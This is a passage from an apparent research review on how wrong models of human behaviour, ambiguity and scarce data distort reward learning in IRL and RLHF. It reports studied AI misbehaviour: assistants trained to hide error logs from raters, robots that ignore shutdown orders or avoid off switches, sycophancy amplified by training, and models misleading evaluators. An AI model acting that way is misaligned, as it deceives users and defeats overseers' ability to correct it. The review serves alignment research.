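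R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal with γ̂. The first part shrinks as the record gets longer, but the second part comes from the wrong discount factor and does not depend on the record.

Suppose the true discount factor is 0.95 and the largest reward is 1, so that nobody can lose more than 20 units. The logarithm in the formula is about 50 for 60 states with two actions each, if every policy could be optimal and the bound has to hold with 95% probability. The limits on the loss are then:

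| Recorded actions | Correct discount factor, 0.95 | Wrong discount factor, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 20 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 90,000 | 13 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 11 |

The wrong discount factor gives the better guarantee up to 90,000 actions and the worse one after that. A lower discount factor leaves fewer policies to choose between, so the observer is less likely to overfit a short record. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of policies, |Π|, falls as γ̂ falls, so keeping |Π| constant here understates the advantage of a lower discount factor. In their experiments on four tasks, a discount factor below the true one also often worked better when data were scarce.

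Cai and colleagues found the same effect from a false assumption about language-model judges. But Xu and colleagues evaluate the reward by the policy it produces in the same environment with the same wrong discount factor, which lets some of the error cancel. They do not test whether the inferred reward would produce a good policy elsewhere.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers reward transfer when people behave exactly as the human model predicts for a reward slightly different from their true one. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to that slightly different reward, but the loss from the difference between the two rewards remains: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." The loss grows with the square of the difference, so halving the difference reduces the loss to a quarter.

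The human model also affects which data are worth collecting. Ghosal and colleagues found demonstrations more informative than comparisons when people chose reliably, but comparisons more informative when people made many mistakes. An observer who overestimates β may therefore misread people's answers and also request demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

### Evidence from real people

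Simulated people have only the faults researchers give them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses simulated demonstrators who pay close attention to some features of a task and none to the others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that work on human suboptimality has assumed that people's policies stay fixed over time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), whose own study had eight participants, calls the reliance on simulated feedback alarming because methods that work with it may fail when real people are inconsistent.

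Real behaviour can at least show that a human model does not fit, and some models fit so badly that no reward can make up for it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) illustrates this with 100 trips by a simulated driver with limited attention. A standard program that assumed unlimited attention was given the driver's true reward and could add any extra reward that would help explain the trips. The driving it produced was still much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

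Fixing a visible mismatch between a human model and people's behaviour may not change the inferred reward much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people plan ahead to the end of the task. The paper's model allows people to look only a few steps ahead, and further in some situations than in others.

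With the new human model, the program correctly predicted 64.7% of actions in new road-crossing episodes, up from 54.9% with the old one, and 71.8% in new highway episodes, up from 62.9%. Yet the rewards inferred with the old and new models had correlations of about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. When the new model was retrained from a different random start, the rewards from its two runs had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the human model therefore altered the reward only slightly more than retraining the same model did.

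Perhaps the players' foresight affects how they act much more than it affects what an observer would infer about their wishes. Both models may also share an unnoticed mistake. Kim and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, because they do not know what the players wanted.

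## What caution can do about each error

An observer who knows that several rewards fit his data can choose an action that does reasonably well under each, ask the person another question, or let the person decide. An observer with a wrong model of human behaviour may become very confident in a single reward and see no reason for caution. This is an argument for treating misspecification as the worse error, even when both errors are equally large.

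In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that assigning probabilities to many possible goals helps a robot find the right goal only if that goal is among them.

Caution can help more with ambiguity than with a wrong model of human behaviour, but only if the learner takes the ambiguity into account. Lazzati and Metelli observe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those consistent with the data and treat it as the true one. A learner that does this is overconfident even when its human model is right.

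### Hedging over the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as a restriction on the reward. A comparison, for instance, leaves only the rewards under which the preferred option scores at least as high as the other. The data-consistent set L contains the rewards that satisfy every restriction. The observer also states what he will use the reward for, in the form of a loss that depends on the true reward r and on his output x. He then picks the output with the smallest worst-case loss:

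choose x to minimise max loss(r, x), with the maximum over all r in L

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss that remains the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use.

In the survey with both orders, the reward difference between A and B lies between −2.0 and 1.0 if first place never counts against an option. An observer who has to estimate the difference should choose the midpoint, −0.5, which is at most 1.5 from the truth. An arbitrary value from the range could be wrong by as much as 3.0.

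If he has to choose for the respondent instead, she loses at most 1.0 when he always chooses B and at most 2.0 when he always chooses A. He can lower her maximum average loss by choosing A with probability 1/3. Her average loss is then 2/3 × 1.0 = 0.67 if A is better by 1.0, and 1/3 × 2.0 = 0.67 if B is better by 2.0.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It searches the set of rewards L for those that give the smallest and largest values for this preference, and returns the midpoint of the two values. The worst-case error, or uninformativeness, is half the gap between them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the actual error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, given an amount of data that grows with 1/ε².

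Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated road, where a driver likes some objects in the lanes more than others. The true difference in value between always steering right and always steering left was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still have been anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64. Rob-ReL's actual error was 0.19, but the range includes positive and negative values, so the feedback did not establish which policy the driver preferred. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no robust solution without more feedback.

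All these guarantees assume that the true reward is in L. If the survey always lists A first and the observer ignores order effects, he calculates a worst-case error of zero, although his estimate is wrong by 1.5.

### Letting the person decide

Suppose an assistant could buy the commuter a non-refundable annual pass. Two rewards fit everything it has observed. Under one, which has a probability of 0.6, the pass is worth 10 units to her. Under the other, it is worth −20. Buying the pass is worth

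0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

on average, so doing nothing is better. But she knows what she wants. If the assistant asks her, she accepts the pass in the good case and refuses it in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this kind of choice. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person who can switch it off. Write U for the value of the action to her. If she always decides correctly, then compared with the better of its other two options, the robot gains

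min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

by letting her decide. For the annual pass, this is the smaller of 6 and 8. The gain is zero if the robot gives either case no probability.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a case of reward ambiguity in which a person's best actions for her true goal are all equally good for another goal. Seeing her take one of them cannot make the assistant certain of the true goal, even if she never makes a mistake.

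A wrong human model can make the assistant certain of a reward when it should still be uncertain. Suppose the assistant has ruled out the reward of −20, although 40% of such commuters have it. It expects 10 units from buying the pass and 10 from asking, so it has no reason to ask. If it buys the pass for everyone, they lose 2 units on average.

Even a slight doubt about her judgement makes this worse. If she decides wrongly with probability e, the uncertain assistant expects 6 − 14e from asking, so it should ask as long as e is below 43%. The overconfident assistant expects 10 × (1 − e) from asking, which is less than 10 for any e above zero, so it buys the pass without asking.

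### Robots that overrule people by mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives orders to a robot. The robot infers her preferences from the orders and decides whether to obey. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's assumptions are right, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and it satisfies her preferences better than one that always obeys.

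A wrong β only rescales the reward inferred by a robot that uses maximum likelihood, so it does not change the robot's actions. A robot that combines her orders with a prior uses β to set how much weight the orders get, so a wrong β can change what it does. This second robot would be the best one if its assumptions were correct, but it is more sensitive to this error.

Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that had a wrong list of the features the human cared about. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, and still did better than if they had always obeyed. Robots with missing features obeyed too rarely, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. A robot with too few features may be unable to represent any reward that would make a sensible order the best choice, so it treats the order as a mistake.

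*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs games in which disobedience is disastrous. A safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky one is worth 2 or −50, depending on her preferences, and both cases are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula and values the bad case at 54 instead of −50. In 5% of games, a robot with this error faces the bad case and takes the risky action whatever she orders, which alone lowers the average result by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in each of the other games, so the average is negative even if she gives the best possible orders.

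An off switch does not help if the robot can ignore it, because the robot's formula favours carrying on. A hard-wired switch raises the average to 0.9, because she can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. But if the robot can earn a little extra by avoiding the place where the switch works, the average becomes negative again. The guarantee that a robot's departures from orders help her on average does not apply here, because it assumes the robot assigns the right probabilities to her possible rewards.

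The robots in these examples are wrong about which rewards are possible, which is a different error from having a wrong model of human behaviour. Both errors affect caution in the same way, because either can lead a learner to assign zero probability to the true reward.

### Signs that a model is wrong

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it been the first order received. A maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever some reward it can represent makes that order the best. Suppose a robot scores three actions on two features as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both others, so an order to take it suggests that a feature is missing. If the robot receives many such orders, it continues to obey after the trial. In simulations with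 a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the trial when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Bobu and colleagues use β as a warning sign. Their robot infers β together with the reward. If every reward it considers fits the person's behaviour badly, it infers a low β, which means that the behaviour looks almost random under any of those rewards. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the behaviour it cannot explain.

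In one study, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right goal. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every goal. In a separate study, another 12 people physically corrected the robot's movements. Estimating β led to lower regret than fixing it when the corrections were about something the robot could not represent, and made no significant difference otherwise.

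But the warning does not always appear when it is needed. From another starting position, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. The warning also appeared when the robot had the right feature, because people found it hard to demonstrate keeping the cup close to the table and a single demonstration looked poorly explained. More varied demonstrations helped in both cases. Even a correct warning does not identify the fault, since a low β can come from a missing feature or from a person who does not choose as the Boltzmann model predicts.

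Conflicting feedback is another sign of a wrong model, because if no reward satisfies all the restrictions, at least one assumption is false. Rob-ReL's guarantee does not cover this case, since it assumes that some reward satisfies every restriction by some margin.

An observer who uses only part of the feedback may never see the conflict. In the survey, someone who ignores order effects infers a difference of 1.0 from the answers with A first and −2.0 from those with B first, and each estimate looks precise on its own. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that this can happen in a class of economic models that give only upper and lower limits. If no value satisfies all the limits, a researcher can reach two contradictory conclusions by using different parts of the model.

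### Ranges that are too narrow

Economists call a related symptom *spurious precision*. If the observer assumes that putting an option first never makes it less likely to be chosen, the log-odds of choosing A when A comes first are an upper limit on A's reward minus B's. The log-odds of choosing A when B comes first are a lower limit.

The assumption is false for one respondent. She prefers A by 0.3, but putting A first lowers her log-odds of choosing A by 1.1, and putting B first raises her log-odds of choosing B by 0.5. The observer therefore gets an upper limit of 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8 and a lower limit of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and no number can satisfy both.

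He may not notice this in a small survey. Suppose he accepts any value that violates neither limit by more than 1.96 standard errors, and that her answers match their long-run frequencies.

| Answers in each order | Accepted values of the reward difference |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.76 to −0.20 |
| 180 | Almost a single point, near −0.49 |
| 500 | None |

The result has the wrong sign, and it looks most precise just before the contradiction becomes visible. In *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2020) explains that a specification test does not solve the problem, because the best one in this setting only checks whether the range is empty. In *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, Andrews and Kwon warn more generally that these tests often miss wrong models, so passing one is not good evidence that a model is right.

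Stoye proposes an interval that is never empty or very short. It combines the usual range with an interval around a compromise between the two limits. With 50 answers in each order, it runs from −0.90 to −0.08. It reflects the sampling error better, but still excludes the true value of 0.3. When the limits contradict each other, the interval covers the compromise, which may be far from the true value.

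An empty set can also be too strict a result. The commuter takes the slightly slower direct train on 47.5% of days, so an observer who assumes optimality has to reject the reward that describes her correctly. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how far the person's return falls short of the best possible under each reward. Under her true reward, the commuter loses only 0.475 × 0.1 = 0.05 units on average. If changing trains were worth 10 units more to her, she would lose 4.8. The observer can then keep the rewards that nearly fit, although he has to decide how large a shortfall to allow.

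### Wrong models that pass every test

A wrong human model passes all these tests if some reward makes it predict what the person does in every situation tested.

For comparisons, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that this happens exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. Suppose someone's true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but C's familiar format adds 3 to its score whenever she chooses quickly. The log-odds of her quick choices are 1 for A over B, −2 for B over C and 1 for C over A. These add up to zero, so her choices pass the test, and the observer wrongly concludes that C is the best option for her.

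He could expose the mistake by showing her C in an unfamiliar format. But if his model treats her habit as a taste for familiar formats, the test won't work, because that taste would lead to the same choices as the habit.

Carey describes a robot that passes the trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues and then does harm. The person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as the same action. It predicts her choices perfectly. When the trial ends, it takes the action it has identified as her preference, but always carries out the bad version. If the good action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores instructions to shut down.

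### When the set is too large to help

An observer who suspects such an error can add the alternative explanation to his model and hedge between the two explanations. Milli and colleagues likewise recommend including too many features in the model rather than too few. But each added possibility can make the safest choice less useful. In the survey, an observer who assumes nothing about order effects cannot rule out any reward difference, so any estimate could be wrong by an unlimited amount.

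Letting the person decide has the same problem, because it also relies on a human model. Suppose the assistant with the annual pass gives equal weight to a sensible human model and to its reverse, in which she always chooses what is worse for her. The assistant then learns nothing from her answer, as if she decided wrongly half the time. Asking is worth 6 − 14 × 0.5 = −1, so the assistant should do nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about a person's preferences and the person is reasonably good at acting on them.

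In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Carey's preferred safeguard is a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. This could limit the harm from a false belief about what the human wants, but it would not correct the belief.

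A more selective approach adds uncertainty only where there is evidence of a problem. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations in which a person attended to some features and neglected others. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. It then asks the person to compare movements that differ in the neglected features, and explains what to look for. In simulation, discarding the unreliable conclusions improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both discarding these conclusions and explaining what to look for helped significantly.

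The method still needs a reliable way to decide which features to be uncertain about. A language model labels some features as irrelevant to the task, and the robot starts with a fairly high probability that those features have no effect on the reward. If the person cares about a feature labelled irrelevant, the robot's questions will tend to avoid it. When the robot also tells her to concentrate on other features, it treats her answers as containing no information about that one.

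## The three errors in preference data for language models

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better. They fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on the Bradley–Terry rule, which treats raters as noisy but unbiased judges. A rater may miss what matters, several rewards may fit her choices equally well, and training may lead the language model to produce answers unlike any she compared.

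### Differences that raters overlook

Suppose one answer to a medical question is correct and another contains a dangerous mistake in a fluent paragraph. If hardly anyone notices the mistake, raters pick each answer about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry rule implies that the two are equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* separates such hidden differences from genuine near-ties. Its human model is

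log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the reward difference the rater would find if she took everything relevant into account. The attention parameter β, which is never negative, determines how much that difference affects her choice. The default η covers habits such as picking the longer answer. Each comparison can have its own β and η, whereas the Bradley–Terry rule sets η to zero and uses the same β for every comparison. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of checking something against the effort. The paper treats it as an approximation that the theory suggests but does not strictly imply.

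An even split between two answers could mean that Δ is 0, that Δ is 3 and nobody paid attention, or that Δ is 3, β is 0.5 and a default contributes −1.5. The paper proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces all the observed choices. If we rule out defaults, a majority for one answer shows that it is better, but differences in attention can still account for a gap of any size.

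Uneven attention can also make the fitted scores rank two answers in the wrong order. For example, answers A, B and C might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If B and C have the same layout, C's faults are easy to spot beside B but not beside A.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention β | Log-odds | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
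| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right in all three comparisons. But if the comparisons are equally common, the Bradley–Terry scores converge to about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C so clearly, and collecting more votes does not change this.

Low attention also makes data less informative. Suppose an observer knows β and that there are no defaults, and wants to tell whether a difference is +1 or −1 with at most a 5% chance of error. The observer needs at least 4 comparisons if β is 1, about 325 if β is 0.1 and about 32,400 if β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number of comparisons is enough. So a hidden difference causes a limited-data error if raters notice it occasionally, and ambiguity if they never do.

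### Evidence from votes and response times

The paper looks for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The paper splits the log-odds into a part that a single set of scores can represent and a cyclic part that such scores cannot represent.

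The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 4.2% in fewer than 1% of cases. The excess seemed largest for coding questions, where checking an answer takes more work, but there were too few votes to be confident of this. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of the cycles. The data combine votes from many people on many questions, and differences in taste between people can also produce cycles, even if each person is consistent. The 4.2% figure also does not measure the total error from raters, because a habit that everyone shares, such as favouring long answers, need not produce cycles.

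A second dataset shows how much attention, effort and skill can vary between people. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference between the bars affected the log-odds of choosing one over the other six times as strongly for some participants as for others. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, so response times added information. The paper recommends recording them when people rate answers. This might help identify near-ties, but the participants could always see both bars, whereas a rater who is unaware of a mistake in an answer may not slow down.

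Pay affects attention too. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider people who check labels suggested by an AI system. If pay depends only on accuracy and the AI is rarely wrong, workers lose little pay by accepting every suggestion. They prove that the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their remedy is to plant known mistakes and pay a bonus to anyone who catches one. Planting mistakes requires knowing the right answer in advance, which is harder when workers are judging which of two answers people would prefer.

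### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an attentive rater can be misled if she sees only part of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that she sees a record such as a log file and forms a belief about what happened. Her choices are Boltzmann-rational with respect to the reward she expects under that belief. If the learner assumes that she saw everything, it learns only how good each course of action looks to her, even from unlimited comparisons.

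In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −7, because the user does not know that anything needs fixing.

An empty log means the assistant either did not try or hid a failure. The rater thinks a hidden failure is only 20% likely, so she values an empty log at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4.

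| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Does not install | 0 | −1.4 |

Training on her feedback therefore produces an assistant that hides errors. If she thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 71%, showing errors would look better to her.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value so that she underestimates its results less. For example, it might fill the log with details the user does not want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that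 looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures, compared with any best policy that does not look best.

### What remains after correcting the model of her beliefs

Now suppose the learner knows exactly what the rater believes when she sees an empty log. Her choices between logs then reveal that

0.8 × (value of not trying) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1.4

on a scale where success is worth 6. The true values, 0 and −7, satisfy this equation, but so do −3 and 5. Under the second pair, hiding errors is worth 5.5 on average and is the best policy. More comparisons between the same logs cannot rule this out, so correcting the human model has turned misspecification into ambiguity.

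Lang and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment with a simulated rater whose choice probabilities the learner knew exactly. The standard method failed in all four cases, while modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three. The remaining failure was due to ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, so they attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which a reward that fits the feedback under the correct human model leads to a worse policy than the standard method does.

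If no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs provably causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Hong and colleagues' bounds also require that only one reward fits the data. Correcting the human model without collecting more informative feedback may therefore help very little.

Their model requires a probability for every possible history of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* replaces these histories with features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, raters approved videos in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. If the learner has information about the raters' beliefs, it can attribute their approval to holding the ball.

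The paper also shows that the learner does not need the exact model of the rater's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of rewards and feedback that the true one allows, and if the feedback still determines the value of every outcome under it. Broadening the model makes the first condition easier to meet but usually makes the second harder, because more rewards fit the feedback. The paper suggests building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is theoretical.

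Later work has also studied the problem beyond toy examples. The same paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on Lang and colleagues' result for AI agents whose evaluators see only part of the agents' work.

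### The same comparisons, different rewards

Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model could give. Many reward functions fit all of those comparisons but differ on other answers, so something other than the raters' choices has to determine which one is learned.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that where preference data leave the reward undetermined, part of what fills the gap comes from the language model that developers started with. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models on the same comparisons with the same settings. They then scored every word in the models' vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

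Reward models built on Llama ranked words about freedom and achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about love and friendship higher. The raters cannot be the source of this difference, because both families learned from the same choices. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models before any reward training.

The gap narrowed as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and closing most of it seemed to require about 100,000. To that extent, it was a limited-data error. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities. If the comparisons rarely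 involve a choice between freedom and love, adding more of the same kind may not change the original ranking.

### Where training takes the language model

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a trained language model may produce answers unlike any in the comparisons. A reward model can therefore have a very low error on its training data and still lead to high regret.

Suppose a reward model scores 99.9% of a language model's answers exactly right. The other 0.1% are useless, but the reward model overrates them by 10 units, which puts them above every correctly scored answer. Its average error is only 0.01 units. If a system generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns a useless answer 1.6% of the time. If it generates 1,000, it does so 63% of the time.

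Developers can limit the damage by keeping the trained model close to the original. For instance, if useless answers made up 0.1% of the original model's output and training makes no answer more than ten times as likely, they can make up at most 1% of the trained model's output. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers. This works if raters recognise the useless answers, because the error comes from a shortage of data, but if raters overrate these answers too, the new comparisons will repeat the error.

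*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) combines the two problems. It considers feedback that is biased in a small share of situations. A learner with limited data may be unable to detect the bias, and training can then make those situations more common.

### Training that amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study language models' tendency to agree with users' mistakes. They assume unlimited comparisons to isolate the effect of biased raters. If raters favour agreement strongly enough, answers that agree with a mistake get a higher average reward than answers that correct it.

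In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(k × reward gap), where k is the strength of the training. If a language model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before training and the reward gap is 0.5, the rate of agreement rises to 29% at k = 1, 75% at k = 5 and 97% at k = 10. A modest bias in the comparisons can therefore dominate the trained model's behaviour.

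To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

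Rater bias may not explain all of these gaps. A reward model can also score a false answer highly because it has not learned the relevant fact. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that reward models can turn a modest imbalance in their training comparisons into a much stronger preference than human judges have, so part of the bias would come from fitting the model.

### Rater bias against the amount of data

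Averaging over many raters cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but have no measurements yet. Even shared shifts that cancel out in the long run would make the data less informative. With a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of ratings, the average of 10,000 ratings would be about as precise as the average of 99 independent ones.

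Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula that separates bias from the amount of data when an AI system supplies the labels. If a learner uses only N labels from the AI, the expected squared error in each training step is

B² + V/N

where B is the AI's bias and V measures the random variation between labels. With n human labels instead, the error is V/n, if V is the same for both. For V = 1 and B² = 0.01, 100 human labels are as good as an unlimited number from the AI. Frankel and colleagues combine the two sources and adjust the mixture during training. But they estimate the AI's bias by treating human labels as correct, so their method cannot detect a bias that human raters share.

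However, one experiment found that random errors did more harm than systematic ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deliberately corrupted the ratings used to train reward models. Random errors lowered the score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.804 with 25% of labels corrupted to 0.722 with 75%, while systematic shifts made almost no difference. But these shifts were errors of calibration, which can leave the order of the answers unchanged, and RewardBench checks only whether a reward model picks the better answer. A tendency to prefer confidently stated mistakes over correct answers would change the order.

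Random errors are also unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that unreliable labels are common in public datasets and notes that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous questions.

These results do not give a general percentage for each source of error, but even a rough correction for bias seems worth trying. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to look for biased comparisons and adjusts how rational the learner assumes the rater was. This improved reward learning even when the detection was imperfect. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

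### Targeted questions

Merker and colleagues' targeted questioning is one remedy when a reward is ambiguous because people's teaching neglected some feature. They tested it with robot arms, not language models. In simulation, discarding unreliable conclusions gave an average gain of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

The simulated people answered exactly as the robot's human model predicted, so these figures do not show what happens when that model is wrong. One easily violated assumption of the model is that when the robot asks someone to focus on a feature, she ignores all the others.

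Suppose the robot asks her to focus on the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. One path keeps the cup further from the laptop, which adds 1 to her reward, but also tilts the cup, which subtracts 2. If she still cares about the tilt, her log-odds of choosing this path are −1 at β = 1. The robot attributes the whole −1 to the distance and infers that she wants the cup closer to the laptop.

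Asking people to focus still helped in the user study, so if its 12 participants behaved differently from the human model, the differences were evidently too small to cancel the benefit. But the researchers had told the participants which four goals to pursue and had given the robot the correct list of neglected features. One participant liked balancing the features, and another was unsure how much priority to give the feature in question.

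Focusing attention also has a drawback when the human model is right. In simulations with one neglected feature, results peaked after a few questions and then declined. The focused answers showed what the person wanted for that feature but not how to weigh it against the other features.

For language models, a similar instruction might be to check an answer for factual errors. This could raise β for mistakes that raters can recognise, but a rater who does not know the relevant fact may still choose the more fluent answer.

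## Where research effort should go

Researchers disagree about which of the three errors to work on first, and some would rather not make AI safety depend on inferred rewards at all.

### Better models of human mistakes

Christiano recommends that researchers studying inverse reinforcement learning for AI safety focus on modelling human mistakes and on finding a better policy than the one a person demonstrates. He advises starting, before anyone needs the answer, on the cases too complex for simple models of error, partly because theoretical work might reveal a different approach that researchers could then test.

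Anca Dragan and her colleagues offer a more practical reason to improve human models. In several of their experiments on simulated people, better models often led to better reward estimates, even when the models were only roughly correct. If this holds generally, each bias that psychologists describe will help reduce misspecification a little, even without a complete theory of human behaviour.

However, the list of biases may leave out an important one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and suggest deriving the biases from a single principle, *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. The commuter who takes the direct train out of habit loses about a minute a day. If comparing the routes every morning would take more time and effort than that minute is worth to her, the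 habit is sensible, and an observer need not conclude that she loves direct trains.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this principle may avoid the problem Mindermann and Armstrong found with simplicity. It counts against the strangest pairs of human model and reward, since nobody saves effort by seeking out the longest journey. It also predicts that if the survey respondent picks the first option to save effort, the order effect should shrink when she has more time or more at stake, whereas a taste for first place should stay the same. But a taste that fades whenever she has time to think would fit the results equally well, so the observer still has to assume that people rarely have such tastes.

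### A theory of ambiguity and misspecification

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Skalse expects every model of human behaviour to be wrong, because a complete account of how preferences turn into behaviour would also tell us how to build an AI with general human abilities. Researchers therefore need to know how much damage a mostly correct model does.

The agenda is a series of linked questions. In what form should people give goals to an AI system? How far can a learned goal be from the intended one before optimising it does harm, and how should we measure that distance? Which learning methods get close enough, and what happens when their assumptions about people are slightly wrong? If we know how large the error can be, how can a system optimise the learned reward safely?

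Skalse considers the question of wrong assumptions about human behaviour crucial, and studies it mainly for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL has far more data than learning from comparisons, because people produce behaviour all the time without being asked for ratings. It may be feasible if small errors in the human model cause only proportionate errors in the reward. Otherwise, Skalse writes, "we should probably give up on IRL".

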